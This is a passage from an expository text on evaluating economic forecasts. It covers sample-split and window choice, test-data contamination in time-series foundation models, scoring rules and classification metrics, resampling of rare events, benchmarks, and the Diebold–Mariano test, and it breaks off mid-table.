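This is consistent with the finding that cross-validation performs poorly on non-stationary series, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues first transformed their data to make them roughly stationary and used *k*-fold cross-validation only to choose settings. A method that makes every setting look 10 percent too accurate can still pick the best one. But that method would be unsuitable for reporting the model's accuracy, or for comparing the model with another whose error the method underestimates by less.

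### Searching for a favorable date

A researcher who splits the data in time order still has to choose when the test period begins. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and the researcher has 100 quarterly forecasts from each. The researcher compares them over the last 10 quarters, the last 20, and so on up to all 100. If the differences in squared error are independent from quarter to quarter, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one of the ten tests will show a significant difference at the 5 percent level. A reader who sees only a significant result can't tell that the researcher ran nine other tests.

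In "Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation" (2012), Peter Reinhard Hansen and Allan Timmermann found that searching over split dates can greatly increase the rate of false discoveries, especially when the search includes short test periods. Long test periods are also better at detecting real differences. They propose testing many possible split dates and applying a stricter threshold to account for the search.

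Test results can also depend on the length of the estimation window. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that researchers who try several lengths may find predictive ability by chance, while those who choose one arbitrarily may miss real predictive ability. Rossi and Inoue instead calculate the test statistic for a wide range of lengths, then compare the average or the largest result with critical values that account for the whole range. They apply the method to exchange-rate models, whose forecasting success often depends on the window length.

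These corrections account for a search over dates or windows, but not over models, variables or transformations. They also can't show why the result changes with the date. To see why, economists can plot the running total of the difference in squared errors between two forecasts. Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal did this for forecasts of US stock returns in "A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction" (2008), and found that much of the apparent success of several models came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. Those years fall within a test that begins in 1965 but not one that begins in 1976.

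Forecasters still have to decide how much past data to use for their next forecast. Inoue, Jin and Rossi, in *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, ask whether someone forecasting inflation in 2014 should use the last 10 years of data or the last 30, and propose choosing the window length with the lowest expected squared error. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, study cross-validation for the same purpose. When comparing models, economists should choose the window using only the training data, as they would any other setting.

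The best window length can also depend on the forecast horizon. In *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, a ten-year rolling window worked well for forecasting US inflation one month ahead but was too short for forecasting six months ahead. At each horizon, the study used the same start date for the test period across all window lengths. Otherwise, longer windows would have been tested on a different period, because they need more data before their first forecast.

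### Test data inside pretrained models

Splitting the data carefully doesn't help if the model has already been trained on the test data. Time-series foundation models are large neural networks trained on huge collections of series, such as electricity use, web traffic and sales. An economist can give such a model the past values of a new series and get a forecast without estimating anything. But the model's developers choose the training data, the data often lack dates, and retraining the model only on data up to, say, 1984 is usually too expensive.

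In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2024), Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar tested six of these models on 120 monthly US series. Three had been trained on a collection that includes a large part of those series. The competitors included two standard econometric models, which the researchers estimated recursively. A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) predicts many series from one another's past values and pulls its coefficients toward simple default values, and a factor model summarizes the many series in a common factor.

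The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of a benchmark that predicts each series from its own last value. A ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the benchmark. The test period runs from 1985 to 2019.

| Model | Median series, 1 month ahead | Median series, 12 months ahead | Worst series, 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
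| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| Chronos (Amazon) | 0.961 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
| Moirai (Salesforce) | 0.999 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| TimesFM (Google) | 1.014 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.979 | 1.101 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 0.995 | 1.068 |

The three best of the original six foundation models were roughly as accurate as the econometric models. But the foundation models' training data could have included the test period, so Carriero and colleagues gave the econometric models a similar advantage. They re-estimated the BVAR and the factor model on all the data up to December 2022 and used them to "forecast" the same months. Both models improved dramatically, beating the benchmark for at least three quarters of the series, and were clearly more accurate than the foundation models.

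The experiment shows how much hindsight can improve forecasts, but not how much it helped the foundation models. The econometric models had a more direct advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same series used in the test. A BVAR with six lags of 120 series has 721 coefficients in each equation, which gives it a lot of flexibility to fit the test period. These series are a tiny part of a foundation model's training data. Two of the three models known to have been trained on them, Lag-Llama and TTM, were not competitive even with the simple benchmark, so having the test data in the training set does not guarantee good forecasts.

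TimesFM forecast the housing series a year ahead with a median error 0.555 times the benchmark's, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007 to 2009. It may have relied on a pattern that precedes such collapses, or its training data may have contained information about this one. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, which makes such successes hard to interpret.

The same uncertainty affects the newest models. Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon, and Carriero and colleagues attribute part of the gains over older versions to genuine progress. That is plausible, particularly since Amazon trained Chronos-2 largely on artificial data. But the test period ended years before its release, so some of the improvement could still come from training on information from that period.

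As with language models, the cleanest test uses only data from after the model's release. Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 came out in 2025, so there is little more than a year of such data so far. Twelve months of 120 series would provide 1,440 one-month-ahead forecasts but far fewer independent tests, because one oil shock or recession can move most of the series at once.

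## How the choice of score picks the winner

After keeping the test data out of the training set, an economist still has to turn each model's errors into a single score. Two reasonable ways of doing this can produce different winners from the same forecasts.

### The mean, the median and other targets

Suppose a bank's loan losses next year will be 1, 2 or 9 million dollars, each with a probability of one third. One forecaster reports the mean, 4 million, and another reports the median, 2 million. The mean has the lower expected squared error, 12.7 against 16.7, but the median has the lower expected absolute error, 2.7 against 3.3. Both forecasters agree on the probabilities, so the contest tests only which number they chose to report.

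Statisticians call a score consistent for a target, such as the mean, if reporting that target gives a forecaster the best expected score whatever the probabilities. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. The mean and median are equal when the distribution is symmetric, so the choice of score matters most for lopsided quantities such as losses, incomes and volatility.

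In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The table gives their average scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
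|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error. Percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome, favors low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Even so, in three of the four surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, 44 to 52 percent of respondents used it.

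A statistician who knew that absolute error would decide the contest could have won with a score of 0.86 by reporting the median, which is 0.455 times the mean here. Gneiting therefore argues that a contest's organizer must announce either the score or the target in advance. Surveys of professional forecasters often just ask for a prediction, so some respondents may report a mean and others a median or the most likely value. When economists compare a model with these forecasters by squared error, which favors the mean, they may penalize the forecasters who reported something else.

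A bank deciding how much capital to hold may want to know the loss it will exceed in only 5 percent of years. Suppose its losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 million dollars, independently each year. The correct forecast is then 95 million every year, but its expected squared error is about 2,858, compared with 1,667 for repeating last year's loss. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a skillful forecast can rank below a naive "no change" forecast in this way. A score that is consistent for this target gives a penalty of 0.95 for each million by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each million by which it falls short. Under that score, the correct forecast has an expected penalty of about 2.4, compared with 16.7 for repeating last year's loss.

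Some targets have no consistent score. Gneiting's example is the average loss in the worst cases, a popular measure of risk in finance. Statisticians later found consistent scores for forecasting that average together with the loss threshold that defines the worst cases.

Even an announced target may not settle the ranking, because several scores can be consistent for it. For a positive quantity such as the variance of a stock's returns, another score that is consistent for the mean is:

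*penalty = outcome/forecast − ln(outcome/forecast) − 1*

Suppose the true mean is 4, and two forecasters report 2 and 7. Squared error favors 2 because it is closer. A score that depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast, and penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily, favors 7. A forecast of exactly 4 would win under both. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a general result by Andrew Patton that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on the score in this way even with unlimited data. Since all economic models are imperfect, it helps to choose a score that reflects the harm the errors would do.

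### Levels, changes and logarithms

The ranking can also depend on whether the economist scores forecasts of a variable's level or of its yearly change. Suppose two models forecast the unemployment rate one and two years ahead. Model A's errors are 1 and 1 percentage points, and model B's are 0.9 and −0.9, so B is more accurate in levels. If the economist scores yearly changes instead, the first year's errors stay the same, because the starting level is known. The second year's error becomes the second error minus the first, which is 0 for A and −1.8 for B, so A is now more accurate overall.

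| | Errors in levels | Mean squared error | Errors in changes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9, −1.8 | 2.025 |

Model B wins when forecasts are scored in levels but loses badly when the same forecasts are scored in changes. *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* (Clements and Hendry, 1993) showed that such reversals can also happen when economists switch from scoring individual variables to scoring combinations of them. Comparing forecasts only one period ahead avoids the problem with levels and changes, because the two errors are then identical.

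They studied a measure that stays the same under these transformations. For forecasts one and two periods ahead, with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, it is:

*E(e₁²) × E(e₂²) − [E(e₁e₂)]²*

Replacing *e*₂ with *e*₂ − *e*₁ leaves the result unchanged. But a model whose two errors are always equal gets a perfect score of 0, however large those errors are. In *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, Scott Armstrong and Robert Fildes also objected that the measure ignores other important criteria and that mean squared error was a poor basis for it. They added that Clements and Hendry had illustrated it with a simulation whose relation to real data was unclear. It seems simpler to score the form of the variable that people will use. A government budgeting for unemployment benefits needs the level, while an investor who trades every month needs the monthly changes.

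Taking logarithms also changes which forecast scores best. If a firm's sales are equally likely to be 50 or 200, the mean is 125. But a forecast of 100, the geometric mean, has the lowest expected squared error in logarithms, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes for scores of this type. Many economists fit a model to the logarithm of a variable and then convert the forecast back. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a median forecast is still the median after this conversion, but a mean forecast is no longer the mean unless the forecaster corrects it. If the errors in logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncorrected forecast is about 12 percent below the mean. Without the correction, the model could lose on squared error even if its economics were right.

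Scoring the whole probability distribution instead of a single number only partly solves this. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome. In an example from *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), one of two wind speed forecasts has the better CRPS for certain outcomes, but the other has the better CRPS when both are converted to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. It avoids this problem because converting the variable multiplies both forecasts' densities by the same factor, so the difference between their scores stays the same. However, it infinitely penalizes any forecast that gave the outcome zero density.

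### Hits, misses and false alarms

For yes-or-no events, every score starts from four counts, which together form a confusion matrix. Suppose a model raises 100 alarms in 1,000 country-years, 40 of which contain a banking crisis:

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 true positives (TP) | 70 false positives (FP) |
| No alarm | 10 false negatives (FN) | 890 true negatives (TN) |

The most common scores combine these counts as follows:

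| Score | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 92% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 30% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 7.3% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.43 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.44 |
| Relative usefulness | 1 − (*c* × FN + FP) / smaller of *c* × (TP + FN) and (FP + TN) | 0.56 if *c* = 9 |

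The model is less accurate than always forecasting "no crisis", which is right 96 percent of the time. F1 ignores true negatives, so easily predicted calm years do not raise it. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between alarms and crises when both are coded as 0 or 1.

Researchers who study financial crises often use relative usefulness, which in this form goes back to Peter Sarlin (2013). It is the fraction by which the model reduces the loss from mistakes, compared with ignoring the model and either never or always raising an alarm, whichever gives the smaller loss. Losses are counted in false alarms, and a missed crisis counts as *c* of them. If *c* is 9, the model's loss is 160, compared with 360 for never raising an alarm, so its usefulness is 0.56. If *c* is 1, the model's loss is 80, compared with 40 for never raising an alarm, so its usefulness is −1 and a policymaker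 should ignore it.

These scores require a threshold, such as "raise an alarm if the probability is above 10 percent". Others, such as the ROC-AUC, use the model's whole ranking. The ROC-AUC is the share of pairs of a crisis and a calm year in which the model ranks the crisis higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model ranks ten country-years from most to least risky, and the two crises are in second and fifth place. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, and the model ranks the crisis higher in 12, so the ROC-AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. This equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls.

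The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. Researchers usually estimate the area under it by averaging the precision at each event's rank. In the example, the two crises rank second and fifth among the country-years, so precision is 1/2 at the first crisis and 2/5 at the second, and the estimated area is their average, 0.45. Precision among the top *k* is the share of the *k* highest-ranked cases that are events. It suits a supervisor with time to examine exactly *k* banks.

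The ranking scores don't show whether the probabilities are right, because halving all of a model's probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), does detect this. Its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, but when events are rare, it can be low even for forecasts that don't distinguish between countries. If crises occur in 4 percent of cases, a constant forecast of 4 percent scores 0.0384 and a constant forecast of 0 scores 0.04.

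### What rarity does to precision

Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the event occurs:

*precision = recall × base rate / [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]*

If 100 of 1,000 cases are events, a model with a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent catches 80 of them and raises 90 false alarms, so its precision is 47 percent. If only 10 are events, it catches 8 and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision is about 7.5 percent. The recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both examples, so the ROC curve does not change.

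ROC-AUC does not depend on the ratio of events to non-events, and economists and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether this is a strength or a weakness. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, considered it a weakness. In their simulations, one classifier found 500 of 1,000 events and raised 160 false alarms among 1,000 non-events. With 10,000 non-events, the same point on the ROC curve meant 1,600 false alarms, and precision fell from about 75 to 25 percent. They also simulated two classifiers with the same ROC-AUC of 0.8. The one that placed many more events at the very top of its ranking had a larger area under the precision-recall curve.

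The ROC and precision-recall areas can also favor different models in practice. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for a type of gene, on data with 111 genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but the highest precision-recall area, 0.106. For forecasts of new connections in a network, *Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction* (2021) cites a then unpublished study in which the two areas favored different methods in about a third of pairwise comparisons.

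Menand and Seshadhri (2024) made a stronger criticism in the same field. In *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, they trained many methods on part of a network and tested them on links they had held out, a task similar to forecasting which products a country will start to export. For each member of the network, they counted how many of a method's ten most likely new links were correct, then divided by ten or by the number of links to be found, whichever was smaller. In a network of bloggers, a simple method based on shared contacts had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 but averaged only 0.26 on this local score. A method called Role2Vec had a ROC-AUC of 0.79 and a local score of 0.01.

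Precision-recall areas were just as high in these tests, at 0.95 and 0.76. This is weak evidence that they are no better, because Menand and Seshadhri calculated both areas on test sets with equal numbers of links and non-links. In the full network, only about one pair of bloggers in 150 is connected. A model with a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would have a precision of 89 percent on the balanced test set, but about 5 percent at the network's real base rate. The high precision-recall areas are therefore a poor guide to how the methods would perform on the whole network. Menand and Seshadhri accept that their local score is less suitable when a forecaster wants to find any new link rather than links for a particular member.

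### The defense of ROC-AUC

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that imbalance does not inflate ROC-AUC. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill on data with one event for every 1, 9 or 99 non-events. The typical ROC-AUC stayed the same, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. In their view, ROC-AUC measures the classifier itself, while the precision-recall area also depends on the dataset used to test it.

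They recommend a partial ROC-AUC for forecasters who care only about the top of the ranking. It uses only the part of the curve with a false-alarm rate of up to, say, 10 percent. In a test on antibodies, an advanced model beat a simple one by 0.02 on the full ROC-AUC but by 0.07 on the partial version. The partial version also distinguished between the two kinds of classifier that Saito and Rehmsmeier had used to argue against ROC-AUC.

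McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived exactly how the two areas differ. Setting the threshold at each event's score in turn and averaging over the events gives:

*ROC-AUC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)*

*precision-recall area = 1 − share of non-events × average of (false-alarm rate / share of cases with an alarm)*

The extra division gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few alarms have been raised. In the ranking of ten country-years, moving the first crisis from second to first place raises the precision-recall area from 0.45 to 0.70, while moving the second crisis from fifth to fourth raises it only to 0.50. Either move alone raises the ROC-AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

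The choice should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the events are. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC if the harm from each kind of mistake is unknown or missed events are especially harmful, and the precision-recall area if false alarms do the most harm. They found 424 papers that claimed the precision-recall area was better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without citing any source.

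They also warn about data that mix groups with different base rates. In one simulation, events occurred in 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other. When they repeatedly chose the change that most increased the area under the precision-recall curve, the ranking improved mainly within the group with more events. In the more realistic version of the experiment, the ranking within the other group got worse. An economist who chooses a crisis model this way could end up with one that works well for countries with frequent crises and badly for the rest.

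ROC-AUC is still disputed. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive when classes are severely imbalanced. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it for the narrower reason that it doesn't control the share of alarms that are false, and proposes maximizing recall under a limit on that share.

Rarity does not bias ROC-AUC, as its defenders argue, so Albora and colleagues' warning about using it to forecast exports was too strong. But its critics are right that it can be a poor guide to a model's practical value. If a model correctly predicts 30 crises, reducing its false alarms from 19 to 10 among 960 calm years raises its precision from 61 to 75 percent but lowers its false-alarm rate by only about one percentage point. ROC-AUC is reasonable for testing whether a theory's variables help predict the risk of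 a crisis, but much less suitable for choosing a model to identify the ten riskiest banks for inspection.

### Why scores from different datasets do not compare

A model that ranks cases at random has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 on any dataset, but its precision-recall area is about equal to the base rate, the share of cases that are events. An area of 0.3 is poor if 30 percent of cases are events and excellent if 1 percent are. Economists can change the base rate by changing the question. Many more cases count as events if the target is a crisis within three years than if it is a crisis next year.

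Adjusting for the base rate does not make precision-recall areas comparable. In the ranking with crises in second and fifth place, replacing each calm year with ten that the model ranks next to each other leaves the ROC-AUC at 0.75. The precision at the two crises falls to 1/11 and 2/32, so the precision-recall area falls from 0.45 to 0.077, and the base rate falls from 20 to 2.4 percent. Subtracting the base rate from the area gives 0.25 for the original data and 0.05 for the new data. Dividing the area by the base rate gives 2.25 and 3.1, so the same ranking looks better on the new data. Richardson and colleagues tried both corrections and a third on their simulated classifiers and found that none worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

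Researchers can at least report the base rate, or calculate the area under the curve at more than one base rate. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), for example, uses both balanced test sets and test sets with ten non-links for every link. This problem does not arise when two models are tested on the same cases.

ROC-AUC is not always comparable between datasets either. Suppose a model has a ROC-AUC of 0.75. The economist then doubles the number of calm years by adding countries with hardly any banks, and the model ranks all the added years below every crisis. The ROC-AUC rises to 0.875 because half of the calm years are now trivial to rank, but the precision-recall area stays the same. Richardson and colleagues also describe this effect and attribute it to an easier task rather than to the imbalance itself.

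### Setting the alarm threshold

If the probabilities are accurate and the economist knows the cost of each error, she can calculate the threshold for raising an alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed crisis costs *c*, and the probability of a crisis is *p*, then staying silent has an expected cost of *pc* and raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. An alarm is therefore worthwhile if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*), which is 10 percent if a missed crisis costs as much as nine false alarms. Maximizing accuracy treats the two errors as equally costly, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, so a model that never predicts a probability above 40 percent would never raise an alarm.

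Many researchers instead try every threshold and report the best result, which is leakage if they do it on the test set. Suppose a model's rankings are random, and the test set contains 10 crises and very many calm years. Recall minus the false-alarm rate should be zero on average at any threshold fixed in advance. (This difference is the relative usefulness if never raising an alarm and always raising one are equally bad.) At the threshold that works best on the test set, the difference averages 0.18, and even with 40 crises it averages just under 0.10. The economist should choose the threshold on the training data, and in recursive evaluation should choose it again at every forecast date.

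A test can also leak information about the outcomes in less obvious ways. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a study of methods for detecting rare cases, sets each method's threshold from the share of rare cases in the dataset. Fraud makes up 0.17 percent of its credit-card data, so the 0.17 percent of transactions that a method ranks as most likely to be fraud count as predicted frauds. This treats all the methods alike, but an economic forecaster does not know in advance how many crises will occur in the next decade.

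The score itself also influences the threshold. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that as events become rarer, thresholds chosen to maximize accuracy, F1 or the Matthews correlation drift toward one extreme, where the model always or never raises an alarm. Nikolopoulos proposes a score that does not depend on the base rate:

*recall / [α × false-alarm rate + (1 − α)]*

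The policymaker chooses α, between 0 and 1, to express how much false alarms matter. In an application to loan defaults, scores of this kind led to thresholds between 4 and 9 percent. These scores suit policymakers for whom a missed event does more harm as such events become rarer. Nikolopoulos argues that this is true of systemic financial risk. But if the harm from a missed event and from a false alarm stays the same however rare the events are, it is right to raise fewer alarms about rarer events, and a score that prevents this would lead to too many false alarms.

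### Resampling the rare cases

An algorithm trained on 40 crises and 960 calm years may learn to predict calm every year. Researchers often deal with this by duplicating crises, creating artificial ones, or discarding calm years until the training set is balanced. The algorithm then detects more crises, but the crisis probabilities it predicts are far too high.

Suppose the researcher keeps all 40 crises and a random 40 of the 960 calm years, or one in 24. This multiplies the odds of a crisis by 24. A country with a true crisis probability of 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9, which become 24 to 9 in the balanced data, so an otherwise accurate model gives it a probability of 73 percent. For a country with the average risk of 4 percent, the model predicts 50 percent. A model that predicted 50 percent for every country would have a Brier score of 0.25 on the original data, compared with 0.0384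 for a constant forecast of 4 percent.

The ranking need not change, so ROC-AUC may not reveal the problem. With a threshold of 50 percent, the balanced model raises an alarm whenever the true probability is above 4 percent. Lowering the threshold to 4 percent with the original data would have the same effect without discarding 920 calm years. A comparison between a resampled neural network and an ordinary regression, both with a threshold of 50 percent, may therefore measure the difference in effective thresholds more than the difference between the models.

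Researchers can correct the probabilities by dividing the predicted odds by 24. In a logistic regression, this is equivalent to subtracting the logarithm of 24 from the intercept, a correction Gary King and Langche Zeng described in "Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data" (2001). With more flexible algorithms the correction may be only approximate, so researchers should check the corrected probabilities against how often events occur in data that were not resampled.

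Researchers also have to split the data into training and test sets before resampling. If they duplicate crises first and then assign cases to random folds, copies of the same crisis end up in both sets, and the model is tested on cases it was trained on. The test set should keep its original base rate. If events make up 1 percent of cases, a model with 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate has a precision of 7.5 percent. Balancing the test set would raise that to 89 percent without improving the forecasts.

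## Benchmarks and tests of whether a difference is real

A root mean squared error of half a percentage point may be good or bad, depending on how well a simple forecast would have done. Economists therefore compare a model's error with that of a benchmark forecast, then test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A poor choice of benchmark or test can make a useless model look good or hide a real improvement.

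### What "no change" already captures

Suppose unemployment has a variance of 4 around its long-run average, and each quarter's deviation from the average is 0.95 times the previous one plus an unpredictable shock. If the correlation between today's rate and the rate to be forecast is ρ, the expected squared errors are:

*historical average: 4*

*no change: 4 × 2(1 − ρ)*

*best possible forecast: 4 × (1 − ρ²)*

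One quarter ahead, ρ is 0.95, so "no change" has an expected squared error of 0.40. The best possible forecast, made with the true equation, has an error of 0.39, which is only 2.5 percent lower. A model with an error of 0.8 would be twice as bad as "no change", but its designer could truthfully report that it reduces the error of the historical average by 80 percent.

The average becomes a more accurate benchmark than "no change" once ρ falls below 0.5, which happens here from 14 quarters ahead. Annual stock returns have almost no autocorrelation, so "no change" has about twice the expected squared error of the average. Any model that roughly predicts the average return will then appear to halve the error compared with "no change".

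*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) replicates a comparison of forecasts of US output growth between 1985 and 2007. Professional forecasters' predictions for the next quarter had a root mean squared error 23 percent lower than a "no change" forecast, which repeats the latest figure, and 7 percent lower than an autoregression. Four quarters ahead, their error was 26 percent lower than that of "no change" and between 2 and 5 percent lower than that of two versions of the autoregression. At both horizons, the difference was statistically significant against "no change" but not against the autoregressions. "No change" is a weak benchmark here because growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

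### Stock returns and the historical average

By the early 2000s many financial economists believed that dividends, interest rates and similar variables could predict the equity premium, the return on stocks minus the return on safe short-term debt. Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, put the published predictors through the same test. For each predictor *x*, they estimated:

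*equity premium this year = a + b × x last year + error*

"A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction" (Welch and Goyal, 2008) re-estimated each model recursively on an expanding window and compared each forecast with a benchmark, the average equity premium up to that date. The data ended in 2005 and for some predictors began in 1872. In the main version, forecasts started 20 years after a predictor's data began. The out-of-sample *R*² is one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the benchmark's, adjusted for the number of coefficients. A negative value means that the model did worse than the historical average after that adjustment.

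| Predictor | In-sample *R*² | Out-of-sample *R*² | Out-of-sample *R*², 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / stock prices | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings / stock prices | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Book value / market value | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment / capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Share of equity in new securities | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |
| Nearly all predictors together | 13.8% | −139.0% | – |

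The equation with nearly all the predictors had one of the best in-sample fits, but its root mean squared error out of sample was 6 percentage points a year higher than the historical average's. A predictor based on consumption, wealth and income had an out-of-sample *R*² of 16.8 percent when Welch and Goyal constructed it with coefficients from the full sample. When they used only data available at each date, the *R*² fell to −4.3 percent.

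Critics objected, as Inoue and Kilian had, that out-of-sample tests have less power than full-sample tests. Welch and Goyal replied that imprecise estimates should worsen forecasts mostly in the early years, when a model has little data, whereas these models did well early and badly late. They also ran simulations in which the book-to-market equation was true and stable. When the equation was significant in-sample, it passed the out-of-sample test 67 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the equations were unstable, but it cannot settle the matter for any one predictor, because the true equation still failed in a third of those simulations.

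John Campbell and Samuel Thompson argued in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* that the models had been used naively. They reasoned that no sensible investor would expect stocks to earn less than safe debt, so they replaced negative forecasts with zero. They also ignored any coefficient whose sign contradicted theory. With these restrictions, predictors that worked in-sample generally beat the historical average. Welch and Goyal tried the restrictions on monthly data and found that they often helped. But seven of the eleven predictors that were significant in-sample still had a negative out-of-sample *R*², and much of the improvement came from the rule against negative forecasts, which applied to the dividend yield in 54 percent of months.

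Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the original study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A few still performed reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

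An earlier version with data to 2020, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, shows that a few more years of data can change the results substantially. The equity share of new securities, the only predictor that had passed the original annual test, now had a negative out-of-sample *R*². In quarterly data, the investment–capital ratio had a positive *R*² of 2.3 percent. Companies' accruals, the part of their reported profits that they have not received in cash, had the highest *R*², between 12 and 17 percent. The test periods include the years in which the original researchers discovered these variables, so even good out-of-sample results partly reflect hindsight.

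### The Diebold–Mariano test

A gap between two average errors may be luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in "Comparing Predictive Accuracy" (1995). It starts from the difference in loss in each period:

*d(t) = loss of forecast A − loss of forecast B*

With squared errors of 4 and 1, for example, *d* is 3. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the expected value of *d* is zero. The test divides the average difference over *P* periods by an estimate of its standard error:

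*DM = average of d / √(long-run variance / P)*

If the test statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the economist rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust *t*-statistic. Calculating it requires only the two series of losses, so the test also works for survey forecasts that come from no known model.

The long-run variance accounts for autocorrelation. When one forecast does unusually well for several quarters in a row, those quarters provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If γ₀ is the variance of *d* and γ₁, γ₂ and so on are its covariances with its own values one, two or more periods earlier, then:

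*long-run variance = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)*

Suppose the difference *d* averages 0.2 over 100 periods and has a standard deviation of 1. If the differences are independent, the long-run variance is 1, the standard error is 0.1 and the statistic is 2.0, just enough to reject equal accuracy. If *d* instead follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, the covariances are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to 4, so the long-run variance is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. The standard error rises to 0.3 and the statistic falls to 0.67, because the 100 periods contain about as much information as 11 independent ones.

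Some autocorrelation in forecast errors is unavoidable when forecasts look several periods ahead, because a single shock affects several overlapping forecasts. The errors of the best possible forecasts made *h* periods ahead are correlated only up to *h* − 1 periods apart, so Diebold and Mariano used only the first *h* − 1 covariances to estimate the variance. This estimate can be negative, in which case the test statistic cannot be calculated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that this happens frequently when there are few forecasts and they look several periods ahead.

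### Strong autocorrelation

A naive benchmark can produce much longer-lasting autocorrelation. An economist who always forecasts 2 percent inflation will be wrong in the same direction for years if inflation stays at 1 percent. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) used simulations to compare a forecast that uses a persistent predictor with one that ignores it. The table shows how often one version of the test rejected equal accuracy at the 5 percent level with 100 forecasts.

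| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Forecasts equally accurate | One forecast more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 99.5% |
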